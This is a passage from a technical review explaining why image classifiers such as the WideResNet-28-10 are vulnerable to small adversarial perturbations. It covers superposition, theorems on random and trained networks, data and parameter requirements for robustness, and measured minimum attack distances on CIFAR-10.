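Interference can also make an absent feature seem present. Suppose 100 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the direction for "wheel". An ordinary photograph contains three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the wheel reading, and the network subtracts 0.5 to suppress such false signals. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, and the network detects a wheel. Each change is small and seemingly unrelated to wheels. In a deep network, these effects can build up at every layer.

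### Toy models and a ResNet-18

Elhage and colleagues had already found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this finding by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the sparsity of the training data because sparser features lead to more superposition. They then changed each input by 10% of the average input norm in the direction that increased the reconstruction error most.

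Networks with more superposition generally had a larger error under attack. With the original attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between superposition and this error was about 0.99. The main exception under the new attack was that networks became less vulnerable when their features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The network stored fewer features per hidden unit. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the normally trained network as in the robust one. In these toy networks, superposition and robustness therefore each affected the other. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters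 as well as their number.

The toy networks reconstruct inputs rather than classify them, and the main attack took only one gradient step. Varying the sparsity also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks with more superposition look more robust, so the true link between superposition and vulnerability may be even stronger.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects superposition, because nobody has a way to change the superposition in a large classifier directly. They took public ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, trained normally or against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 5. Superposition in these networks can't be measured directly either, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned set.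 Rebuilding the activations should be harder if the layer stores more overlapping features.

When allowed the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, and could think of no other cause. But adversarial training may also make a network discard fragile features. Its activations would then contain less detail and be easier to rebuild, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

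They also found that attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, images attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated 128, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. The increase is consistent with interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also need more features to describe any unusual input.

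### Predicting the attack from the arrangement of features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the arrangement of features predicts which perturbation an attack will find. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into fewer hidden units and then computes a logit for each class. They always knew the correct class, so they could discard any perturbation that changed it.

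For example, a network with four classes and two hidden units might give the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first logit is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the second is the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4. If the evidence is (0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10), the first two logits are 0.50 and 0.40, so the network correctly predicts class 1.

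An attacker changes each value by 0.03 to get (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its logit is now 0.44 and class 2's is 0.46, so the network is wrong. Half of the attack's effect came from evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not have affected the choice between classes 1 and 2.

More overlap does not always cause this. If three classes form a triangle, as in the earlier example, interference lowers all three logits without changing their order, so the prediction stays correct.

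In general, the L2 perturbation that best moves the input from class s towards class t is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction the network uses to read class c. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30.

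This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD approximately follows. Removing superposition gives better evidence that it is a cause. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks at each budget tested produced no adversarial examples. With the number of hidden units fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose.

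### Transfer through a shared arrangement

The four-class example also shows why an attack may or may not transfer. Suppose a second network places class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3. The same perturbation leaves its first two logits unchanged at 0.50 and 0.40, so the attack has no effect. If the second network's directions were instead those of the first, all rotated by the same angle, every dot product would be unchanged and the attack would work equally well.

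Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together. Under each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks that had different random starting weights.

| Inputs in the training data | Arrangement of features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Differed widely between networks | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
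| All correlated in a fixed cycle | Nearly identical | 98% |

Correlations in the data can therefore lead separately trained networks to the same arrangement and the same weaknesses. These transfer rates come from the artificial task, so they don't show how much of the transfer between image classifiers comes from such correlations.

For photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They placed a narrow layer before the final logits to force the classes to overlap. On CIFAR-10, they predicted from the final weights how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions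 and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions.

The network with two dimensions had a clean accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for ten dimensions, so the clearest result comes from a poor classifier. Strong weight decay produced a similar effect without a narrow layer, reducing the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. However, the correlation measures the structure of an attack, and a low value doesn't mean that a network is robust.

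Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They expect it to matter most in networks with little room for their features, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 has 640 channels before its final layer and only ten classes, so overlap between class directions in that layer is unlikely to be its main weakness. Earlier layers, however, may store many more features than they have channels.

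### Fragile patterns and overlapping storage

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way for a network to store patterns. Each can cause adversarial examples without the other. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can add up the weak features without storing them separately. Their directions then never overlap, but the classifier is still easy to fool. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is real evidence for its class, and the adversarial examples disappear when the network has enough dimensions.

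The two explanations probably combine in a real network. A faint texture may predict "cat" well, and the network may store it in a direction that overlaps with many others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on this overlap. That would fit Crawford and colleagues' finding that filtered images do not guarantee robust features. But reducing the overlap can't protect a network that relies on a pattern an attacker can reverse directly.

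The experiment with wrong labels does not settle which cause matters more. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts the same result, because an attack through interference still contains pieces of useful features. The four-class example supports their argument. An attack towards class 2 raises the evidence for class 2 whatever the original class was, while its effects on classes 1 and 3 cancel on average over the three possible original classes. A new network trained on such perturbations would learn the correct evidence for class 2, even though the attacks had worked partly through interference. To separate the two causes in an image classifier, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between its features without changing the features, and they do not yet have a method for this.

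## From 2018: explanations from weights, training and data

Fragile features and overlapping storage both arise during training. A network with random starting weights has not learned anything yet, so any adversarial examples it has must come from its architecture and those weights. Several groups have proved that such networks have adversarial examples. Others have found that gradient descent can produce a fragile two-layer network when a robust one exists. Further results concern how much data and how many weights a robust classifier needs, whatever method trains it.

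### Random weights

An untrained network has no correct answers, so in this work an adversarial example is an input whose score changes sign after a small perturbation. The simplest case is a linear score w·x with random weights. The distance from x to the boundary is the length of x's component along w, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d, as with random noise. A random boundary through the origin therefore passes close to almost every input.

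The ratio ‖x‖/√d is the root mean square of the colour values. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a length ‖x‖ of about 30, so the ratio is 30/55, or about 0.5, the same as the benchmark L2 radius. By the dual-norm formula, the matching L-infinity distance is about 0.012, or 3/255. Both figures depend on which colour value is set to zero. Subtracting the average colour from every image first, as is common, lowers the L2 figure to about 0.25.

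Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that random ReLU networks with several layers have adversarial examples at nearly the same distance, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can produce an output in any direction, even if we delete most of its columns. Inactive neurons have the same effect as deleted columns, so the gradient stays large whichever ReLUs are inactive. Following the gradient a short distance therefore changes the sign of the score. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a robust classifier exists, whereas the concentration theorems of Shafahi and colleagues depend on how the images are distributed.

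They also tested a few trained networks, with two to eight layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, that had learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled each digit to an L2 norm of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That fits the theory, but it is a small test on an easy dataset.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the requirement that layers narrow, for two-layer networks. Their ReLU theorem covers hidden layers wider than the input, up to a nearly exponential width. If the input has length √d, the score and the L2 norm of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes until the perturbation's length approaches √d. The network is therefore almost linear over a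 long distance, and one step of length about 1 changes the score's sign. Bubeck and colleagues call this a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. They add that for ReLU networks a single direction would also work for every input.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks with only a mild condition on width in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). Montanari and Wu removed the width condition in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). For two-layer networks, they proved that the perturbation needed shrinks toward zero relative to the input as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow.

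### A proof for convolutional networks

All these theorems concern fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every input value, but image classifiers mostly use convolutions. Daniely showed in 2025 that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but his bound on their distance was larger than ‖x‖/√d, and he gave no way to find them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that adversarial examples exist at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d and that a single gradient step can find them. They describe this distance as essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier typically requires a perturbation of this order.

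Their proof has three steps:

1. The score is bounded. The usual starting weights are scaled so that values do not grow from layer to layer. If every input value lies between −1 and 1, the score is very likely to lie between −a and a, for some constant a.
2. The gradient is not small. The proof assumes an activation function whose slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero. A random weight vector is equally likely to produce r or −r, so each neuron has a reasonable chance of passing on the signal. At least a tenth of them very probably do, and a fixed share of the gradient survives each layer.
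3. The gradient barely changes nearby. It is spread over so many values that no single neuron has much influence on it. Within the distance that the attacker needs, it therefore changes by at most a third of its length.

Suppose a = 1, the score is 1 and the gradient has an L2 norm of 2. The attacker takes a step of length 1 against the gradient. If the gradient stayed constant, the score would fall by 2. Since the gradient may change by up to a third, the score falls by at least 4/3, to −1/3 or below, and its sign flips.

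The third step requires a limit on how far a random convolution can stretch its input. A convolution's matrix is huge but contains few independent weights, so standard random matrix theory gives poor limits. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies. The convolution acts on each frequency separately through a small matrix, for which the standard theory gives good limits.

The theorem shows that the step has a constant length but does not give the constant. The values in the proof are very loose. Even with one convolutional layer and the most favourable activation, they allow a step of almost 15,000, while the largest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image is 55. The theorem therefore establishes how the distance scales with image size, but the agreement with the benchmark radius of 0.5 is only suggestive.

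The theorem's assumptions also exclude a WideResNet-28-10. The activation must be smooth, which rules out the ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too. The network in the theorem has no skip connections or batch normalisation and keeps the same resolution throughout. The number of channels cannot grow much from one layer to the next, whereas the WideResNet goes from 3 to 16 to 160. The input must also have many channels, but a colour photograph has only three.

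The largest gap is that the theorems assume random weights. An untrained network's score is small relative to its gradient for every image, because the network has not yet learned to separate the classes. Training raises the margin on the training images, and could in principle raise it much faster than the gradient. The theorems show that a network starts out fragile and that robustness has to be learned, but they don't show whether standard training produces it.

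### How gradient descent chooses among solutions

A network with more weights than training images can usually fit them in many different ways. Gradient descent favours some of these solutions over others, even when the loss does not distinguish between them. Researchers call this its implicit bias, and it is a common explanation for why large networks generalise well.

Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, identified the bias for a family of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the network outputs a score f(x). Once gradient descent with tiny steps classifies every training example correctly, it keeps enlarging the weights to lower the loss further. The relative sizes of the weights then settle towards a solution of

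minimise ½‖θ‖₂² such that yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ contains all the weights. More precisely, they approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the best solution. Training thus tends to separate the classes with weights that are as small as possible.

For a linear classifier, small weights also mean a large L2 distance to the boundary, so the bias promotes robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that the same bias can reduce robustness in a two-layer ReLU network. The paper illustrates this with a dataset of d training inputs, where input i is √d in position i and zero elsewhere. The first half have the label 1 and the rest −1. With d = 3,072, each input has a length of 55 and any two are 78 apart, so a classifier could tolerate large perturbations.

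One such classifier has a hidden neuron for each training input. Neuron j computes

ReLU(2xⱼ/√d − 1),

and the network adds the outputs of the neurons for class 1 and subtracts the others. For input i, neuron i outputs 1 and every other neuron is far below its threshold. An attacker has to raise some other value by more than √d/2, or about 28, before another neuron responds at all.

Now suppose we drop the threshold and halve the weight, so that neuron j computes ReLU(xⱼ/√d). The network still gives every training input the correct score of 1 or −1. But all the other neurons are now at the point where they begin to respond. For an input of class 1, the attacker raises each of the 1,536 values that belong to class −1 by 4/√d, or 0.07. Each of those neurons then outputs only 4/3,072, but together they subtract 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 2√2, or about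 2.8, and one half as large brings the score to zero.

A third network goes further in the same direction, with only two hidden neurons, one for each class. Each neuron adds up all the values that belong to its class and divides the sum by √d. The table compares the three networks for d = 3,072. A ReLU network's output stays the same if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number, so the table gives the smallest sum of squared weights that this rescaling allows.

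| Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights | L2 distance at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| One per input, with a threshold | about 6,150 | 28 |
| One per input, without a threshold | about 111 | 1.4 |
| One per class | about 2.8 | 1.0 |

The robust network needs by far the largest weights because it has to keep thousands of neurons below their thresholds. A preference for small weights therefore disfavors this network.

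The general theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each class also makes up a fixed share of the data, every solution the bias can lead to has adversarial examples at a distance of order √(d/m) from every training input, where m is the number of training examples. The same perturbation, a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, works for every input, with its sign chosen according to the input's class. It also works for every network that this training could produce, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

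For exactly perpendicular inputs in d dimensions, the theorem covers at most about d/3 examples, or 1,024 when d is 3,072. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets of random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. In each experiment, at least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest correct score, and a single small perturbation changed the class of all of these points. The size of the perturbation stayed almost the same as the network's width varied from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

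### Clustered data and new examples

With random labels, a network can learn nothing that generalises, and the theorem covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new examples. The paper's data form k clusters, each normally distributed around its own centre. The centres are nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d, and all points in a cluster share a label.

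They proved that two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained in the same way, classify new points from these clusters almost perfectly. The networks still have adversarial examples at a distance of order √(d/k). Another two-layer network, with one neuron per cluster and a threshold for each, classifies the data just as well and withstands perturbations of √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is far more robust than the trained network.

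The mechanism is the same as in the example. In the robust network, only one neuron responds near a given point, so an attacker can affect the score only through that neuron. The trained network responds to perturbations in the directions of all k centres, so k small effects add up. The same bias produces both good generalisation and fragility.

The theorem establishes little for data with the dimension of CIFAR-10, d = 3,072. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise has typical length 1, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, so the factor √k is at most 3, before unknown constants. If the noise is as long as the centres, which the theorem permits in very high dimensions, no number of clusters satisfies the conditions at this dimension.

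Going from two layers to a deep network is also a large step. Lyu and Li's result requires that multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Residual networks do not have this property in general, because skip connections pass their input on unchanged, although later work covers a somewhat broader family of networks. The bias also emerges fully only after very long training. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than the loss at which people stop training image classifiers.

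### Avoiding the bias

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the same tendency in terms of features. They proved that on clustered data, gradient descent leads each hidden neuron to learn an average of several cluster centres instead of a single centre. The two-neuron network in the table is an extreme case because each neuron combines all the inputs of its class. An attacker can then move an image against the whole average at once. Li and colleagues also observed feature averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which makes it more relevant to photographs than the theorem alone would make it.

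They suggest that more detailed labels can help. If the labels distinguish only cats from dogs, a network can average the features of sitting cats, sleeping cats and black cats. Giving each of these its own label encourages the network to keep their features separate, and the classes can be merged after training.

Min and Vidal changed the activation function instead. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), they showed that on similar clustered data, gradient descent can find a robust two-layer network if the neurons use a polynomial version of the ReLU, which raises its output to a power. The second network in the table shows why this could help. The attack relied on 1,536 neurons that each output 4/3,072, or about 0.0013, for a total of 2. Cubing every neuron's output would leave a correct output of 1 unchanged but reduce that total to about 0.000003.

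The fragility therefore depends on the combination of data, labels and architecture, and is not a fixed property of gradient descent. No one has shown that either remedy makes a deep image classifier robust at the benchmark radii.

### The extra data that robustness needs

Training for robustness may fail because there are too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two Gaussian classes with opposite means. In this setting, robust learning under L-infinity perturbations can require more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55.

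Suppose an input has 3,072 values. Each value has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner estimates the means by averaging the training examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each value by 0.5, which is half the distance from a class mean to zero.

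| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | about 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

With a single example, each weight has a correct value of 1 and an error of about 5. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary test input. But an attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the L1 norm of the weights, and the errors make that norm larger. The average absolute weight is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 2.0 per value, while the correct signal contributes only 1.

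More data solves the problem here because the classes can be separated robustly once the means are known. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, even perfect knowledge of the distribution would not help.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real image datasets, and picked the best result across several network sizes and training budgets. It took many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. This matches the gap Yang and colleagues found between an adversarially trained network's robustness on its training images and on new ones.

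The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. One measures whether predictions are correct on unaltered images, and the other measures whether they stay the same under perturbation. The second can be measured without labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using unlabelled images in adversarial training improved robust accuracy on new images.

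More training data does not always narrow the gap between how well robust and standard models perform on unaltered test data, however. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that, for simple models and L-infinity attacks, additional examples can at first widen this gap, and they identified when it begins to shrink.

A shortage of data better explains why adversarial training falls short on new images than why standard training fails. A model trained on too few images could still be robust on those images, but standard networks are fragile even on their training images, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

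### The universal law of robustness

The number of weights may also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on how steep a fitted function must be in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), extending an earlier result for two-layer networks. If a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

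L ≥ √(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. L is the steepest rate at which the output changes anywhere. About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit, with L around 1, needs about nd.

The law applies to neural networks of any depth and to many other functions, whatever method trains them. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, list its three assumptions:

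- The labels contain some noise, so that part of each label cannot be predicted from the input.
- A small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Isoperimetry is the concentration property behind the theorems on spheres and cubes. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L, it requires

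P(|f(x) − E[f(x)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant and the inputs are scaled to have a typical length of about 1. A function that changes slowly is therefore almost constant over most inputs.

This makes random labels hard for a smooth function to fit. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. The function cannot take both values often, so it must take one of them with probability below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that one fixed function fits n examples with random labels is then roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law.

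*The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the data requires, and explains why the proof relies on isoperimetry. A general inequality for bounded functions also limits the chance of fitting random labels, but it doesn't account for the function's smoothness. Isoperimetry gives a much stronger limit for smooth functions in high dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved a weaker bound, of order √(n/p), for any distribution on a bounded region. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the restriction on parameter size for two-layer networks.

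For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, so if photographs met the assumptions, L would have to be at least √(154/36.5), or about 2, under the law. At that slope, lowering an output from 1 to 0 takes a perturbation half as long as a typical input. CIFAR-10 photographs typically lie at an L2 distance of about 14 from the average colour, so that perturbation would have an L2 norm of about 7, far more than either benchmark budget allows. Unless the unknown constants are large, the law therefore does not rule out a WideResNet-28-10 that fits its training images and is robust at both radii.

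The bound is probably even weaker for real photographs. They vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which reduces the effective d, and most CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so there is less noise to fit.

The law makes having enough parameters a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but it does not guarantee that a larger network will be smooth or that training will find the smooth solution. Frei and colleagues show this with a theorem in which the trained network stays fragile however wide it is. The constant L also describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space, which need not be near a photograph, so a large L does not prove that any particular image has an adversarial example nearby.

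## From 2020: the standard WideResNet at the benchmark radii

The explanations so far give reasons why a trained network may be fragile, but few predict how large a perturbation it can withstand. That has to be measured, and the WideResNet-28-10 is one of the most thoroughly attacked networks.

RobustBench has listed a WideResNet with standard training at the bottom of its L-infinity and L2 tables for CIFAR-10 since 2020. The network classifies 94.78% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is 0.00% at both an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5. A copy of the website from late 2020 and the package page of Croce and colleagues as it stood in May 2026 both give these figures.

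The same network is still fairly accurate on photographs with ordinary defects such as added noise, blur and fog, classifying 73.46% correctly in tests by Croce and colleagues. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, it got 74.4% right, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, because adversarial training improves accuracy averaged over all the defects. Fog changes colour values by far more than 8/255, but it is not designed to fool the network.

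### Measured minimum distances

A robust accuracy of zero doesn't show how much of the budget the attack needed. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured the minimum L2 distance for a WideResNet-28-10 that they had trained themselves. Their attack, DDN for short, fixes the length of the perturbation at each iteration and adjusts that length by trial:

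1. It starts with a length of 1.
2. It takes a step along the loss gradient, after rescaling the gradient to a standard length so that its size doesn't matter.
3. If the image before the step already fooled the network, it shortens the permitted length by 5%. Otherwise it lengthens it by 5%.
4. It rescales the whole perturbation to the new length, rounds the colour values to whole levels, and repeats.

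About 41 reductions in a row shrink the length from 1 to 0.12, and a hundred shrink it to 0.006. That is one and a half levels in a single colour value, so the attack can find the smallest possible change to an image file.

Rony and colleagues ran DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the standard network and on an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. The last row of the table uses the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image.

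| Attack | Standard: median L2 distance | Standard: accuracy at L2 0.5 | Adversarial: median L2 distance | Adversarial: accuracy at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.424 | 38.3% | 1.116 | 69.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.127 | 0.2% | 0.825 | 67.9% |
| DDN | 0.137 | 0.1% | 0.818 | 68.0% |
| Shortest of the three | 0.122 | 0.1% | 0.815 | 67.6% |

The median is the radius at which robust accuracy falls to about 50%. For the standard network that radius is 0.122, less than a quarter of the benchmark budget. DDN's median of 0.137 is equivalent to changing about 1,220 of the 3,072 colour values by one level each, which nobody would see.

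Standard networks also fail well inside the L-infinity budget of 8/255. The accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' standard network fell from 66.5% at 1/255 to 3.7% at 3/255, and the true figures may be lower because the attack aimed at one chosen wrong class. On Carlini and Wagner's small network, the average perturbation was about 0.008, or roughly 2/255.

All these distances are upper estimates, and some attacks overestimate badly. With DeepFool alone, the standard network's measured robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 would be 38.3%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, including RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It took the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image and plotted a combined curve of robust accuracy against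 the radius. The area under such a curve is the average minimum distance, counting images the network misclassifies without any perturbation as zero. The paper scored each attack by how close its own curve came to the combined one, with 100% for a perfect match.

Averaged over the five networks, the best L2 attack was DDN, with 92.9%, and the best L-infinity attack was targeted Auto-PGD, with 97.6%. No attack found the shortest perturbation every time, so even the combined median of 0.122 is probably a little too high. Scores also varied between implementations of the same attack. Under L-infinity, the original Auto-PGD code scored 97.5%, but another library's version scored 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues traced the lower score to the library's default of restarting the attack from five random points, which uses up the allowance before the attack has tried small budgets.

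*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) provides an indirect check on RobustBench's own copy of the network. It tests several attacks on the first 1,000 test images, using this network and two adversarially trained ones. The attacks include FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). For each attack, the paper reports the geometric mean of the three networks' median L2 distances. These means range only from 0.38 to 0.43, so very different methods largely agree.

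The product of the three medians is therefore as low as 0.38³, or about 0.055. Rony and colleagues found medians of 0.58 and 0.82 for two adversarially trained networks. If the two in this test had similar medians, the standard network's median would be 0.055/(0.58 × 0.82), or about 0.12, and it would be smaller if they were more robust. This is a rough inference, but it agrees with the direct measurement on the other standard WideResNet-28-10.

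### The margin and the gradient of one image

The first-order formula gives the minimum distance as the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. The following numbers are invented, but they give distances close to the measured ones.

Suppose a standard network gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" logit that is 10 higher than each of the other nine. The gradient of the margin has an L2 norm of 80. The estimated L2 distance is then

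ρ₂ ≈ 10/80 = 0.125.

The L-infinity distance requires the L1 norm of the gradient. To first order, the ratio of the two distances equals the ratio of the two gradient norms, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. On Carlini and Wagner's small network the average distances were 0.17 and 0.008, so the ratio was about 21. With the same ratio here, the L1 norm is 21 × 80 = 1,680, and

ρ∞ ≈ 10/1,680 ≈ 0.006, or 1.5/255.

At the benchmark radii, the formula predicts that the margin will fall by 0.5 × 80 = 40 under L2 and by 8/255 × 1,680 ≈ 53 under L-infinity. A fall of just over 10 is enough to make the network misclassify the image, so the attack would still succeed if the formula overestimated the fall by a factor of three.

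Now take an adversarially trained network whose "cat" logit leads the others by only 3, with a much flatter gradient.

| | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 3 |
| Probability of "cat" | 99.96% | 69% |
| L2 norm of the margin's gradient | 80 | 4 |
| Estimated L2 distance | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Predicted fall in the margin at L2 0.5 | 40 | 2 |

The second network assigns its prediction a lower probability, but the photograph is six times as far from being misclassified, because the margin is about a third as large and the gradient a twentieth. The softmax probability depends only on the logits at the photograph, not on how quickly they change nearby. A network can therefore assign a probability near 1 to its predicted class even when the image lies right next to the decision boundary.

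Among real networks, too, robust ones are usually much less confident than standard ones. Croce and colleagues call robust networks significantly underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence.

The estimate is only a starting point, because the gradient can change even over these short distances. DeepFool repeats the calculation after every move but never goes back to shorten its path. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it did almost as well as DDN, with a median of 0.150 to DDN's 0.132. On the WideResNet-28-10, its median was three times DDN's. The larger network may be less linear near its images, which would fit the many linear pieces that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted. Part of the gap could also come from the code, because Rony and colleagues used the DeepFool implementation from the Foolbox library, which scored only 40.6% under L2 in AttackBench.

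### The same architecture with different training

Rony and colleagues' robust network gives the cleanest comparison between standard and adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the 50,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 training images for 200 passes, then for 30 more with each image perturbed by up to 1 in L2 using DDN. The final network classified 89.0% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 67.6%, compared with 0.1% for the standard network, and at a radius of 1 it was 39.9%, compared with 0%. In RobustBench's later test with AutoAttack, its accuracy at 0.5 was 66.44%.

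Both networks had the same architecture and were trained without extra images, so the difference comes from adversarial training, apart from any effect of the 30 additional passes. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by several percentage points. A network with convolutions, skip connections, 28 layers and 36.5 million parameters doesn't necessarily fail at this radius.

Under L-infinity, the contrast is just as large but harder to interpret. In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%. Its adversarial training used 20 million synthetic images, 400 times the number of real ones. This result shows that the architecture can combine high accuracy with considerable robustness at 8/255. Comparing it with the standard network doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the perturbations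 and how much from the extra images, because the two networks' training differed in both.

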